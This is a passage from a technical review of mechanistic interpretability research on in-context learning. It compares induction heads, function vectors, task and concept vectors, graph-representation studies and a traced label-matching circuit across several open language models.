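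| FV heads, sparing the top induction heads | substantial loss, with a wider gap between the two ablations in larger models | smaller effect, with a narrower gap in larger models |

Both kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the smallest model. Removing either kind from the smallest models changed the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads did.

The opposite results on the two measures explain much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues, whose evidence came from the token-loss difference.

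The comparison between induction heads and FV heads favours FV heads because of how each kind is selected. The induction score measures attention on random tokens, while the FV score measures how much a head's output helps the model give the right answer in few-shot tasks. Removing heads that were selected for their effect on few-shot answers is likely to change those answers. Testing on new tasks shows that the selection generalises, but does not remove this advantage.

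Exclusion has a related problem. It spares any induction head that is among the most useful heads for few-shot tasks, and the remaining induction heads then turn out not to be very useful. The spared heads may help with the task through their induction behaviour. The results show that a high induction score is a poor guide to a head's importance once the top FV heads are set aside, but they can't rule out that token matching contributes to what those FV heads do.

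### Changes during training

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked both scores over eight checkpoints during each Pythia model's training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, when their scores rose sharply before levelling off or declining slightly. FV heads appeared around step 16,000, and their scores kept rising gradually until the end of training.

Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time the induction heads appeared, long before the FV heads did. The earliest gains therefore can't be due to strong FV heads. They could come from induction heads or from something else the model learned at that stage.

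Many individual heads changed roles. Heads that ended as strong FV heads often had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no changes in the other direction. They offered two conjectures to explain this:

- Induction heads may be an early version of FV heads. A model first learns the simpler mechanism, which helps it to learn the more effective one, and some heads then abandon the first for the second.
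- FV heads may combine induction with another mechanism. Their induction scores would then fall because their attention has to serve several purposes, and not because they have stopped performing induction.

They considered the first conjecture better supported, but acknowledged that some FV heads had low induction scores throughout training. They suggested testing the conjecture by removing induction heads during training to see whether FV heads still formed. The HAPAX experiment comes close to this test, and FV heads formed there too. Strong induction heads therefore don't seem to be a necessary stage in their formation, though the remaining prefix matching may have helped.

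Yin and Steinhardt argued against the second conjecture because removing FV heads without significant induction scores still greatly reduced accuracy. But they spared only the top 2% of induction heads, while a typical FV head was at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, so many of the heads they removed may have performed some induction. The second conjecture therefore remains possible, though it is unclear how much induction those heads performed, because most heads have low scores and so even a high percentile can correspond to a low score.

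### From the most important heads to a small set

These experiments make a good case that the top FV heads matter more than an average head or a typical induction head. The further claim that a few such heads are responsible for a model's ability to learn in context needs more support.

One part of the ablation results does favour a small set. Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of heads, starting with those with the highest induction scores, and protected only the top 2% of FV heads. Because the two scores are correlated, they probably removed many heads with moderately high FV scores. Yet the larger models lost no more accuracy than they did when random heads were removed, so those heads seem to contribute much less to few-shot tasks than the top 2% do.

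However, at least 80% of the heads and all the MLPs remained in place, so the result does not show that the protected heads are sufficient. Removing the protected heads instead does not show that a model loses the whole capacity without them, because any accuracy above chance that remains after removing the top 2% must come from the other 98%. Removing 20% of the heads in a large model also means removing about 200, which is not a small set.

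Selecting heads by their average score across tasks also favours heads that serve many tasks. Todd and colleagues averaged the scores for GPT-J over 18 abstractive tasks, and the highest average was about 0.053. A head that raised the probability of the right answer by 0.5 on one task and had no effect on the other 17 would average 0.028, so it would rank below a head that raised the probability by just 0.03 on every task. The first head might be essential for its one task and still miss the top 2%. Todd and colleagues found that the highest-scoring heads were fairly consistent across tasks, which supports a shared set but does not rule out additional specialists.

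The score is also limited because it tests one head at a time. Yin and Steinhardt found very low FV scores in Llama 2 (7B) compared with most of the other models, and suggested that its architecture might be the reason. Todd and colleagues had found a much smaller difference, with a maximum score of about 0.047 in Llama 2 (7B) and 0.053 in GPT-J. Part of the discrepancy may be due to the choice of tasks, since Todd and colleagues included only abstractive tasks that the model could already do, while Yin and Steinhardt also included extractive tasks.

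Heads with low individual scores can still have a large effect together. In Llama 2 (70B), the highest individual score was only about 0.037, but the sum of 100 heads restored 83.8% of performance without demonstrations, more than in either of the other models in the table. The signal therefore seems to be spread over many heads rather than concentrated in one or two.

Yin and Steinhardt also found no clear trend in FV scores with model size, although the gap between the two ablations widened in larger models. The 1B and 1.4B Pythia models had unusually high scores. Their heads have more dimensions than those of other models of similar size, so each head may carry more of the task. So although FV heads matter more as a group in larger models, each head doesn't necessarily matter more.

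### Restoring a task and performing it normally

Restoring an answer with a function vector is also weaker evidence about normal processing than it may seem. With the vector, GPT-J reached 90.8% accuracy on prompts with shuffled answers, but those prompts still provided the format and ten examples of possible answers. With the vector and no demonstrations, it reached 57.5%. Some of the difference probably comes from information in the prompt that the vector doesn't carry.

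Yin and Steinhardt likewise tested function vectors from all their models on 40 tasks, using prompts with shuffled answers. The vectors restored most of the lost accuracy in nearly every model, including Llama 2 (7B) despite its low scores. The exception was Pythia 2.8B, whose heads have only 80 dimensions, compared with 128 in other models of similar size. Its heads may be too small to encode the task well, but one model is weak evidence for this.

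The gap is wider on tasks that involve lists. In Todd and colleagues' tests, GPT-J correctly gave the past tense of the last verb in a list 89% of the time with ten demonstrations, but only 18% with the function vector alone. Llama 2 (70B) correctly translated the last word of a list into French 84% of the time with demonstrations and 13% with the vector.

The gap can also go the other way. Todd and colleagues formed a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list by adding and subtracting the vectors for three other tasks:

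$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}.$$

GPT-J scored 60% with this vector and no demonstrations, compared with 32% with ten demonstrations. Llama 2 (13B) scored only 37% with a vector built the same way, compared with 86% with ten demonstrations. The GPT-J result shows that a model may be able to perform a task that it often fails to infer from its prompt. The effect of an artificial vector therefore doesn't directly measure how the model normally performs the task.

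### Tasks that one vector does not capture

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argued that a single task vector has a mathematical limit. They analysed simplified transformers whose attention has no softmax function, and conjectured that a task vector acts like one demonstration formed by mixing the original ones. If the mixed input is $x_v$ and the mixed output is $y_v$, the model then estimates the task as

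$$W = y_v x_v^\top.$$

This matrix has rank one, so it maps every input to a multiple of the same vector, $y_v$. Now suppose the task is to swap the case of letters. The model needs both $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$. Since $x$ and $y$ must then be multiples of the same vector, $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ to both sides gives $x = cy$, so $c^2 = 1$. The only solutions are $y = x$, which is copying, and $y = -x$.

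Dong and colleagues tested Llama-7B on mixtures of a task and its inverse, using task vectors like those Hendel and colleagues extracted. The first two columns of the table show the vector's accuracy (%) on each direction separately, and the last two compare its accuracy on the mixture with that of ten demonstrations.

| Task | Vector, first direction | Vector, inverse | Vector, mixture | Demonstrations, mixture |
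|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 91 | 99 | 55 | 100 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 95 | 97 | 41 | 80 |
| Singular to plural | 78 | 89 | 51 | 76 |
| English to Italian | 78 | 74 | 47 | 70 |
| English to French | 84 | 70 | 35 | 54 |

On mixed letters, the model usually chose the right letter but often the wrong case. The vector did much better on copying (98%) and antonyms (73%), which the theory treats as the two special cases. Translation into French is less informative because the model also had trouble with the mixture when given demonstrations.

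The results fit the conjecture, but the rank-one limit may not apply strictly to real language models. By the same argument, a rank-one matrix could not map each day of the week to the next, with Sunday leading back to Monday, because all seven days would need the same encoding. Yet Todd and colleagues found that a function vector improved accuracy on a "next item" task, and their examples with GPT-J included Sunday to Monday and December to January. The later layers are nonlinear and already contain knowledge of the days of the week, so a vector may be able to select a relation that it couldn't encode as a matrix. The vectors in the two experiments also differ, since one replaces the whole residual stream and the other adds the output of selected heads.

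More recent tests found larger gaps on tasks where the output depends on the detailed order of the input. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, compared several methods in four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. Their own method starts from an exact description of how demonstrations change a head's output:

$$u = w\,u' + b.$$

Here $u'$ is what the head would produce if it could not attend to the demonstrations, $w$ is the share of its attention outside them, and $b$ is their contribution to its output. Xiong and colleagues averaged $w$ and $b$ over prompts, then applied the averages to every head on prompts without demonstrations. They call the result a task operator. Unlike a fixed vector, it rescales the head's current output, so its effect depends on the query. The results for Qwen3-8B, in %, were as follows.

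| Task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.0 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 67.2 | 68.8 |
| Uppercase | 0.0 | 94.5 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reversing a sequence | 0.0 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| Removing duplicates | 0.0 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 58.8 | 73.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 90.8 |

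Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.4% on reversal and 37.5% on removing duplicates when given demonstrations, but only 6.3% and 2.3% with the function vector. Some of the low scores may reflect how Xiong and colleagues extracted the vectors rather than a general limit. In Qwen3-4B, for example, the function vector scored 94.5% on uppercase but zero on translation, where a task vector reached 43.8%.

Where the intervention takes place seems to explain much of the gap on sequences. When Xiong and colleagues applied their operator in Qwen3-4B only to the fixed words of the prompt template, translation was unaffected, but reversal fell from 39.1% to 7.8%. Reversal also required changes at the positions of the input and of the answer as the model generated it, which a function vector acting only at the end of the prompt would miss.

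A few combinations of layer and position mattered most, but they differed between tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were mainly at template positions for the uppercase task and at output positions in the middle layers for removing duplicates. These differences show that a single set of heads and positions, chosen by averaging over simple tasks, can miss much of what a harder task needs. They don't show that only a few heads matter, because each combination includes all the heads in a layer.

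For classification, *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses an earlier distinction between recognising the possible labels and learning which inputs go with which label. The sentiment vector that Todd and colleagues extracted from GPT-J had "positive" and "negative" among its top tokens, but adding it to prompts without demonstrations had little effect on accuracy. The vector seems to encode the possible labels but not to help the model choose between them.

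The FV score may also overlook heads that help with this choice. In the sentiment prompt, the invented head's average output supports "foo" and "bar" equally. Inserting this average into a shuffled prompt would not help the model choose between them, so the head could get a low FV score even if the model depended on it for every answer.

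## Whether these heads represent concepts independently of format

Todd and colleagues extracted their function vector for antonyms from open-ended prompts. A multiple-choice question can test the same relation by listing four words and asking for the letter of the correct one. If FV heads represent the relation itself, their outputs should be similar for both kinds of prompt, but if they represent how to answer one kind of question, their outputs could differ.

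### Comparing a head's outputs across prompts

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, investigated whether attention heads represent concepts independently of format, using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. The method takes a head's output at the last token of each prompt and calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It then tests whether prompts that share a concept tend to have more similar outputs than prompts that don't. They extended this work in *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026).

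In this invented example, two prompts ask for antonyms and two ask for categories (as in "apple" and "fruit"). Each concept has one open-ended and one multiple-choice prompt. The four prompts form six pairs.

| Pair | Same concept | Same format | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open-ended / antonym, multiple-choice | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Category, open-ended / category, multiple-choice | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
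| Antonym, open-ended / category, open-ended | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Antonym, multiple-choice / category, multiple-choice | 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Antonym, open-ended / category, multiple-choice | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Antonym, multiple-choice / category, open-ended | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

A head's concept score is Spearman's rank correlation between its similarities and the "same concept" column. For head B, the two pairs with the same concept have the highest similarities, so they get ranks 6 and 5, and the other pairs get 4, 3, 2 and 1. In the "same concept" column, the ones tie at rank 5.5 and the zeros at 2.5. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is

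$$\rho = \frac{12}{\sqrt{17.5 \times 12}} \approx 0.83,$$

which is the highest score possible with so many ties. Using the "same format" column instead gives head B a score of 0. Head A has the opposite scores, 0 for concept and 0.83 for format.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

In the later paper, Opiełka and colleagues applied this method to two Llama 3.1 models (8B and 70B) and two Qwen 2.5 models (7B and 72B). They used seven relations, including antonyms, causes and effects, and plurals. The prompts came in three formats, which were open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice in English. They used 50 prompts for each relation in each format, or 1,050 in all.

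They ranked the heads by concept score and, separately, by FV score averaged over all the formats. They then summed the outputs of the heads with the highest concept scores and called the result a concept vector. This vector represents a relation such as "opposite of", whereas the concept induction heads of Feucht and colleagues copy the meaning of a particular word.

In Llama 3.1 70B, with five heads in each set, function vectors clustered by question type, with an average similarity of 0.90 within a type, even across different relations. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors clustered by relation but retained some information about the format. Their average similarity within a question type was 0.55.

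Changing the language mattered less. In the earlier paper, function vectors for open-ended antonyms in English and French clustered together. The answer letters don't seem to cause the multiple-choice cluster, because it remained when Opiełka and colleagues had the model answer with the chosen word instead.

The near-orthogonality doesn't establish their conclusion that function vectors contain no linearly accessible representation of the relation that is the same in every format. Suppose the first two numbers in a vector stand for "antonym" and "category", and the last two for "open-ended" and "multiple-choice". The vectors might then be (1, 0, 5, 0) for open-ended antonyms, (1, 0, 0, 5) for multiple-choice antonyms and (0, 1, 0, 5) for multiple-choice categories. The antonym component is identical in both formats, yet the two antonym vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.04, while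 the two multiple-choice vectors have a similarity of 0.96.

Patching between formats suggests that the FV heads carry some information usable in both. When Opiełka and colleagues took the average output of a single head on multiple-choice prompts and patched it into corrupted open-ended English prompts, the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. In the other direction, the largest effect was only 0.02, perhaps because choosing a letter takes steps that an open-ended prompt doesn't require. For every pair of formats, the five most effective heads included one to four of the top five FV heads and none of the top five concept heads.

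In all four models, the two rankings shared none of their top five heads and at most four of their top 20. The rankings overlapped more further down. In Llama 3.1 8B, 28 heads were in the top 100 of both rankings, compared with about 10 expected by chance among 1,024 heads.

Concept vectors cluster by concept, which is unsurprising because Opiełka and colleagues chose their heads for that property. It is more informative that such heads exist and that most of them are not among the heads with the largest effect on the answer.

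### Steering with the two kinds of vector

Opiełka and colleagues then tested whether adding a concept vector changes a model's output. They mixed demonstrations of two tasks in one prompt, such as English antonyms and English–French translation. The models normally gave the translation, and the researchers tried to make them give the antonym instead.

For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B initially gave a 49% probability to the first token of a French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the tokens whose probabilities increased most, in percentage points, when the researchers added each vector.

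| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English antonyms | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French antonyms | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice English antonyms | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", and the bracket begins a multiple-choice answer. The function vector therefore carried over the format of its source, while with the concept vector the format mostly depended on the prompt. In another test, concept vectors from English antonym prompts made the model more likely to produce Spanish antonyms when the prompt contained Spanish ones.

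The difference is unusually clear for this query. Across relations and models, function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects when the formats differed. The best results came from using one to five heads, depending on the model, and multiplying the vectors by 10 or 15. Without demonstrations, concept vectors had almost no effect.

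In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues concluded from a similar test that the models use concept vectors. But as with function vectors, steering doesn't show what the model relies on in normal processing. The 2026 paper is more cautious. It suggests that concept heads may detect the relation and FV heads may then carry it out, or that concept heads may be a backup the model rarely needs. Both kinds of head are most common in similar layers, which fits either explanation.

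### Relations without a shared representation

The earlier paper also looked for invariant representations of "previous" and "next" in the two Llama models and found none. One version of "next" used familiar lists, as in Monday to Tuesday or seven to eight, and another used sequences such as ". a c . * b . d", where the answer is "b", the first letter after the asterisk. The concept heads' outputs instead clustered by familiar lists or by whether the items were words or letters.

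These versions differ more than an open-ended antonym question differs from a multiple-choice one. To continue a list of weekdays, the model has to recall an order from training, while in the asterisk task it has to find a position in the prompt and skip any dots. A model could do both well without a common representation of "next". Opiełka and colleagues link the lack of a common representation to models' difficulty in generalising to unfamiliar sequences of letters, but this result alone doesn't show that the lack causes the difficulty.

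### Separable tasks and accuracy

Earlier work suggested that a model's accuracy depends on how clearly it distinguishes between tasks. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, divided in-context learning into encoding, in which the model infers the task, and decoding, in which it applies a suitable procedure. Six of their 12 tasks asked for the first word of a given part of speech in a sentence, and the other six asked for the result of a logical operation, such as AND or XOR, on two binary numbers.

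One study measured how well a model encoded a task by taking its activation just before the answer and finding the ten most similar activations from other prompts. If most of these came from prompts with the same task, the task counted as correctly decoded. In Llama-3.1-8B, tasks that were easier to decode generally had higher accuracy. For example, activations for nouns and the AND operation formed distinct clusters, while those for prepositions and XNOR overlapped with activations from prompts that had no consistent task. Larger Llama and Gemma models showed the same correlation, as did checkpoints from the training of OLMo-7B.

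A task that was common in training could be both easy to recognise and easy to perform, so the correlation between the two doesn't show that one causes the other. Han, Song and colleagues therefore replaced a layer's output with its average over other prompts for the same task. This improved accuracy by about 14% on parts of speech but only 2% on logical operations. Using averages from prompts without a consistent task lowered accuracy by about 15% on parts of speech and 6% on logical operations.

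They also fine-tuned either the first ten layers or the last ten. Fine-tuning the early layers made the tasks easier to decode and gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning the late ones, by about 37% on parts of speech and 24% on logical operations. This fits their account, but fine-tuning the early layers also changes the input to every later layer, so the improvement may not all come from clearer encodings.

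In their other experiments, a small transformer learned three kinds of regression even though its activations for them overlapped heavily, so good performance doesn't always require separable encodings. The researchers suggest that a single algorithm could solve all three. A correct encoding also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since Opiełka and colleagues found that the concept heads' outputs could match the right relation even when Llama gave the wrong answer.

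### When a decodable structure is a by-product

A structure that researchers can decode may also be a by-product of some other computation. A dispute about graphs is one example. In 2025, Park, Lee and colleagues arranged 16 unrelated words in a four-by-four grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk on it, moving to an adjacent word at each step. The model had to predict a neighbour of the current word. As the walk went on, its predictions became accurate, and its average activations for the words came to form a grid. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations and that this enables it to do the task.

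Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, reproduced these results and proposed a simpler explanation. Any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk must be its neighbour, so an induction circuit can do the task without representing the grid. Without ablation, the model assigned a total probability of about 0.90 to valid neighbours. Zero-ablating the top 32 induction heads reduced this to about 0.40, and ablating the top 32 previous-token heads reduced it to about 0.30. Ablating 32 random heads reduced it only to about 0.85.

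The grid remained when Arditi removed the induction heads but not when he removed the previous-token heads. A model can therefore have the grid in its activations and still do the task badly. Previous-token heads could also produce the grid by accident. The preceding word is always a neighbour in this task, so averaging a word's activations over many occurrences mixes in information about its neighbours.

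Arditi tested this with a random vector $e_i$ for each word. He added the average of the vectors of its neighbours $N(i)$:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j.$$

Before this step, all the vectors are nearly orthogonal. Afterwards, two adjacent words in the middle of the grid have a cosine similarity of about 0.4, while the similarity between words in opposite corners remains near 0. Arditi used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and the vectors formed a clear grid along the two main directions. As he acknowledges, this doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear in the model, since previous-token heads are active from the start.

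Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, objected that the grid affects the predictions. Removing a three-dimensional subspace containing most of the grid lowered the probability of valid neighbours from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. But the activations for the 16 words differ most in this subspace. Removing it may therefore damage information about individual words that an induction circuit needs, and a random subspace would contain hardly any of that information. The result shows that the predictions depend on this subspace, but not that the model uses the grid as a map.

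Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) compared the grid with a ring of 16 words in *Belief or Circuitry?*. They took two prompts, one for each graph, whose walks ended on the same word, and patched the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into the other. In late layers, this almost completely transferred the preference for one graph's neighbours over the other's. The patch also promoted steps that had never occurred in the receiving prompt, which they take as evidence that copying alone doesn't explain the behaviour.

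But the activation came from the other prompt, where the model could have copied those steps. In a grid prompt of 1,400 words, each of the 48 possible steps occurs about 29 times on average. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations to new ring prompts is a better test, because this vector doesn't come from a single prompt. The vector recovered about 45% of the difference in preference, while control vectors had almost no effect. But it was much less effective at promoting steps that were missing from the ring prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inference of the graph operate together. There is good evidence for a signal that distinguishes the graphs, but that signal could still be built from copied steps.

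A task that copying can't solve would be more informative. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models often form such graph representations but cannot use them flexibly. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) argues that demonstrations can help. In its task, the model is given a random walk and then pairs of words that are two steps apart, one to the right of the other. Repeating what followed the current word no longer gives the answer.

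### Resolving an unstated intermediate entity

Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-27B a task where an intermediate answer could help. One prompt is "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Mumbai, New Delhi. Shanghai," and the right continuation is "Beijing". The model could go directly from the city to the capital, or first work out the country, which is not named in the prompt.

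If the model works out the country, the same representation should be useful for other questions. Hong and colleagues therefore varied both halves of the pairs, using cities, universities or landmarks from more than 40 countries as inputs and capitals or telephone calling codes as outputs. With 20 demonstrations, the model was highly accurate.

The researchers then patched the outputs of attention heads at the last token from one kind of prompt into another. For example, the source prompt might pair universities with calling codes and end with EPFL, which is in Switzerland, while the receiving prompt pairs cities with capitals and ends with Birmingham. If a head carries the country, the patch should make the model answer "Bern", the capital of Switzerland. Neither prompt has this as its correct answer, so a head that carried only the source prompt's finished answer could not produce it.

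A small number of heads had this effect, and the strongest was a pair in layer 24 (heads 30 and 31). Before the patch, the capital of the source country typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands among possible next tokens. Patching only this pair moved the capital into the top ten in at least 73% of cases and made it the top prediction in more than 40%. The pair's outputs also clustered by country, regardless of the input and output types.

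Another set of heads, mostly in later layers, responded to the type of answer. Their outputs were similar whenever a prompt asked for capitals, even when the researchers had shuffled the capitals so that none matched its city. This suggests the later heads help turn the country into its capital or calling code.

The by-product objection is much weaker here, because the patches changed the answer in the way the hypothesis predicted. Such tests are necessary because the country can be decodable even when the model makes little use of it. With only two demonstrations, the pair's outputs already distinguished countries to some extent, but patching them had little effect on the answer.

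These heads may not "resolve" the country themselves. Hong and colleagues patched them at the last position, so earlier layers could already have identified Switzerland at the tokens of "EPFL", and the heads could then have copied the result there. The representation was independent of the type of question, but every prompt used the same layout of pairs separated by commas and full stops, so these experiments didn't test whether it would stay the same in a multiple-choice format. The representation also identifies the country of one query, so it is closer to the word meanings that concept induction heads copy than to the task information in a function vector.

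The researchers found a similar mechanism for companies using prompts that paired products with founders, although the model was less accurate on these prompts. Gemma-2-2B had a weaker and noisier version of the mechanism for countries and did much worse on the task.

### Following a numerical parameter

A latent concept can also be a number. In another experiment, Hong and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to add an unstated constant $k$. Given "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2,", the model should infer that $k$ is 4 and answer 6. The transformers had two layers with one attention head each.

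The researchers averaged the output of the second layer's head over 200 sequences for each value of $k$. The resulting vectors lay almost exactly on a line, in order of $k$, with more than 99.9% of their variation in a single direction. To test whether the model used this order, they mixed the vectors for the smallest and largest values:

$$t = (1-\beta)\,t_{\min} + \beta\,t_{\max}.$$

If the constants run from 1 to 10 and $\beta$ is one third, the mixture should make the model add 4. Across the mixtures tested, the expected answer was usually the model's first choice and almost always among its top three, so the position along the line controls what the model adds.

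A similar pattern appeared when a transformer had to continue a path around a circle of unknown radius. Two directions accounted for 94–97% of the variation between the vectors for different radii, and mixing the vectors for a small and a large circle produced points at intermediate distances from the centre. These experiments give clear causal evidence that a transformer can represent a latent number in a compact and orderly way. They can't show whether a larger model would confine that representation to a few heads, because each layer of these transformers had only one head.

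## Matching the query's class to the demonstrations: a traced circuit

A model can answer the sentiment prompt by comparing the last sentence with the demonstrations and choosing one of the two labels it has already seen. Gao and Gao traced this choice through the base versions of Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have not been trained to follow instructions. In their account, each label token stores the class of the sentence before it, and late attention heads copy the labels whose stored class matches the query's.

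The study covers only tasks with two classes, short sentences, up to twelve demonstrations and labels that are nearly always single tokens. Some prompts used topics or sentiment as the classes. Others used strings of invented words, such as "kludom trolom blidom" and "tratak grodak gridak", where the last letter of each word indicates the class. A model could sort these strings by spelling, so results on them are weaker evidence of concept matching than results on ordinary sentences.

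### Earlier work on label tokens

*Label Words are Anchors* (2023) proposed that label tokens gather information about the demonstrations in a model's early layers, and that later layers read it from those tokens to make the prediction. In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) then looked for the attention heads that read this information. They gave Llama-7B and GPT-J sentences labeled "foo" or "bar" and found six heads in each model that promote "foo" and six that promote "bar".

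When they disabled the six heads for the correct label, average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 24.4%. In Llama-7B, disabling the six "foo" heads lowered accuracy from 86.0% to almost zero on prompts where "foo" was right, but raised it from 89.0% to 99.2% where "bar" was right. The ablation biased the model against one label, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model could no longer tell the two classes apart.

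When Yu and Ananiadou swapped the labels in Llama-7B's demonstrations, changing the right answer from "foo" to "bar", the "foo" heads' attention to "foo" tokens fell by 21.8% and the "bar" heads' attention to "bar" tokens rose by 91.4%. They suggested that the values in these heads carry the label, while the queries and keys measure how similar the new sentence is to each demonstration.

*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho et al., 2024) tested a similar account by blocking attention between particular tokens in Llama 3 8B. With four demonstrations, the model averaged 68.6% accuracy on six classification tasks. Blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the labels lowered this by 10.2 points, while blocking the same number of random connections had almost no effect. But removing the demonstrations entirely lowered accuracy by 17.9 points,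 so some information from them must reach the answer by other routes.

### What a label token stores

Gao and Gao used pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect and patched activations at the label tokens from one prompt into the other. In the label swap, they exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt but kept the sentences the same, which makes the other label correct. Patching lowered the original answer's margin by 7.18 nats in Qwen, 5.55 in SmolLM3 and 4.92 in Llama.

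Patching the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer reproduced these changes exactly, but this is not evidence about what the models have learned, because it would also happen in an untrained transformer. The two prompts differ only at the label tokens, so if every other position receives the label tokens' keys and values from the swapped prompt, it must compute exactly what it would compute in that prompt.

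In Qwen, patching only the values at the label tokens in layers 21–29 accounted for 86% of the label swap's effect. Gao and Gao also patched keys and values separately for the eight heads that attended most selectively to labels.

The sentence swap kept the labels but replaced one demonstration's sentence with one of the other class, so a "foo" that had followed a compliment might now follow a complaint. The control used another sentence of the same class and length as the original. The table shows the change in Qwen's margin, in nats.

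| Change to the prompt | Full effect | Eight heads' keys | Eight heads' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence replaced, other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |
| One sentence replaced, same class | +0.08 | within 0.06 of zero | within 0.06 of zero |

The label affects the answer through the values, and the sentence's class affects it through the keys. The invented attention head separated match from output in the same way. The control shows that the result depends on the sentence's class and not on its other details.

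The separation is clear in these eight heads, but their keys accounted for only about a fifth of the sentence swap's effect. Patching the label tokens throughout layers 21–29 accounted for 2.35 of the 2.87 nats. In Llama, where the sentence swap changed the margin by only 0.23 nats, the effect came almost entirely from the label tokens in layers 7–20. But Gao and Gao patched keys and values together in Llama, so this result shows where the class is but doesn't separate it from the label.

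### How the class reaches the label token

A label token's embedding contains nothing about the preceding sentence, so attention heads have to carry the sentence's class to the label. In Qwen, about twenty writer heads in layers 10–23 do most of this. They attend from the label token to the words of its sentence and add the class to the residual stream at the label. For a given task, they write along a single direction, $u$, whichever label the sentence has. One direction is enough for two classes, since complaints can have a positive value on it and compliments a negative one.

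The writing seems to work best when spread over several layers. Gao and Gao tested this in SmolLM3 on prompts that the model couldn't solve by itself. They supplied the query's class and added $u$ to the label tokens. Adding it all at one layer raised the margin by 0.37 nats, and dividing the same amount among four layers raised it by 0.56. With twice the amount, the gain was 0.20 at one layer and 0.69 across four. They take this as a sign that each layer processes what earlier writers have added.

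*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) reports that in Gemma-2 2B, the representations of later demonstrations also contain information from earlier ones, especially the one immediately before. Some tasks needed this more than others, and on some, a simpler circuit that only collected information from each demonstration did nearly as well.

The models failed on some rules no matter how many demonstrations Gao and Gao provided, including whether a word had an odd or even number of letters, what its third letter was, and rules about digits. The models did not represent these properties linearly at the final arrow. When the researchers added a class direction by hand, both to the label tokens that should match and to the query, accuracy on the odd-or-even rule rose from 50% to 71%. Adding it in only one place did not help.

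In this test, the researchers had already sorted the words for the model. The test shows that the later parts of the circuit can use a class once they have it, but it is only indirect evidence that the model failed because a class was missing. Gao and Gao suggest more generally that a model can learn from demonstrations only the distinctions it already represents, but they acknowledge that the evidence for this is correlational.

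### Matching the query and copying the label

The model also needs the query's class at the final arrow. In Qwen, two heads in layers 22 and 23 carry much of this information. Replacing the query with a sentence of the other class changed the margin by 1.33 nats, and patching in the outputs of these two heads alone changed it by 0.53 nats, 40% as much. Patching random pairs of heads from the same layers changed it by less than 0.05. SmolLM3 and Llama spread this step over more heads.

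The model represents "complaint" in nearly orthogonal directions at the query and at a label token, with a cosine similarity of only 0.07. An attention head can still match them, because its separate matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can map the two directions to vectors that point the same way.

Two further results suggest that later heads use the query's code in this way. About 64% of what the two heads wrote lay in the directions that later heads use to match classes, compared with 4% for random directions. When the researchers held the attention queries in layers 24–35 at their original values, the patch lost 93% of its effect, so the two heads change the answer almost entirely by changing where later heads attend.

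Those later heads include the reader heads, which attend from the final arrow to label tokens with a matching class and copy the label. Ablating twenty readers in Qwen lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. With rare words as labels, patching the outputs of the twenty readers after a sentence swap accounted for 1.08 nats of a 1.80-nat change, or 60%. Twenty readers accounted for about half of the corresponding change in Llama and all of it in SmolLM3.

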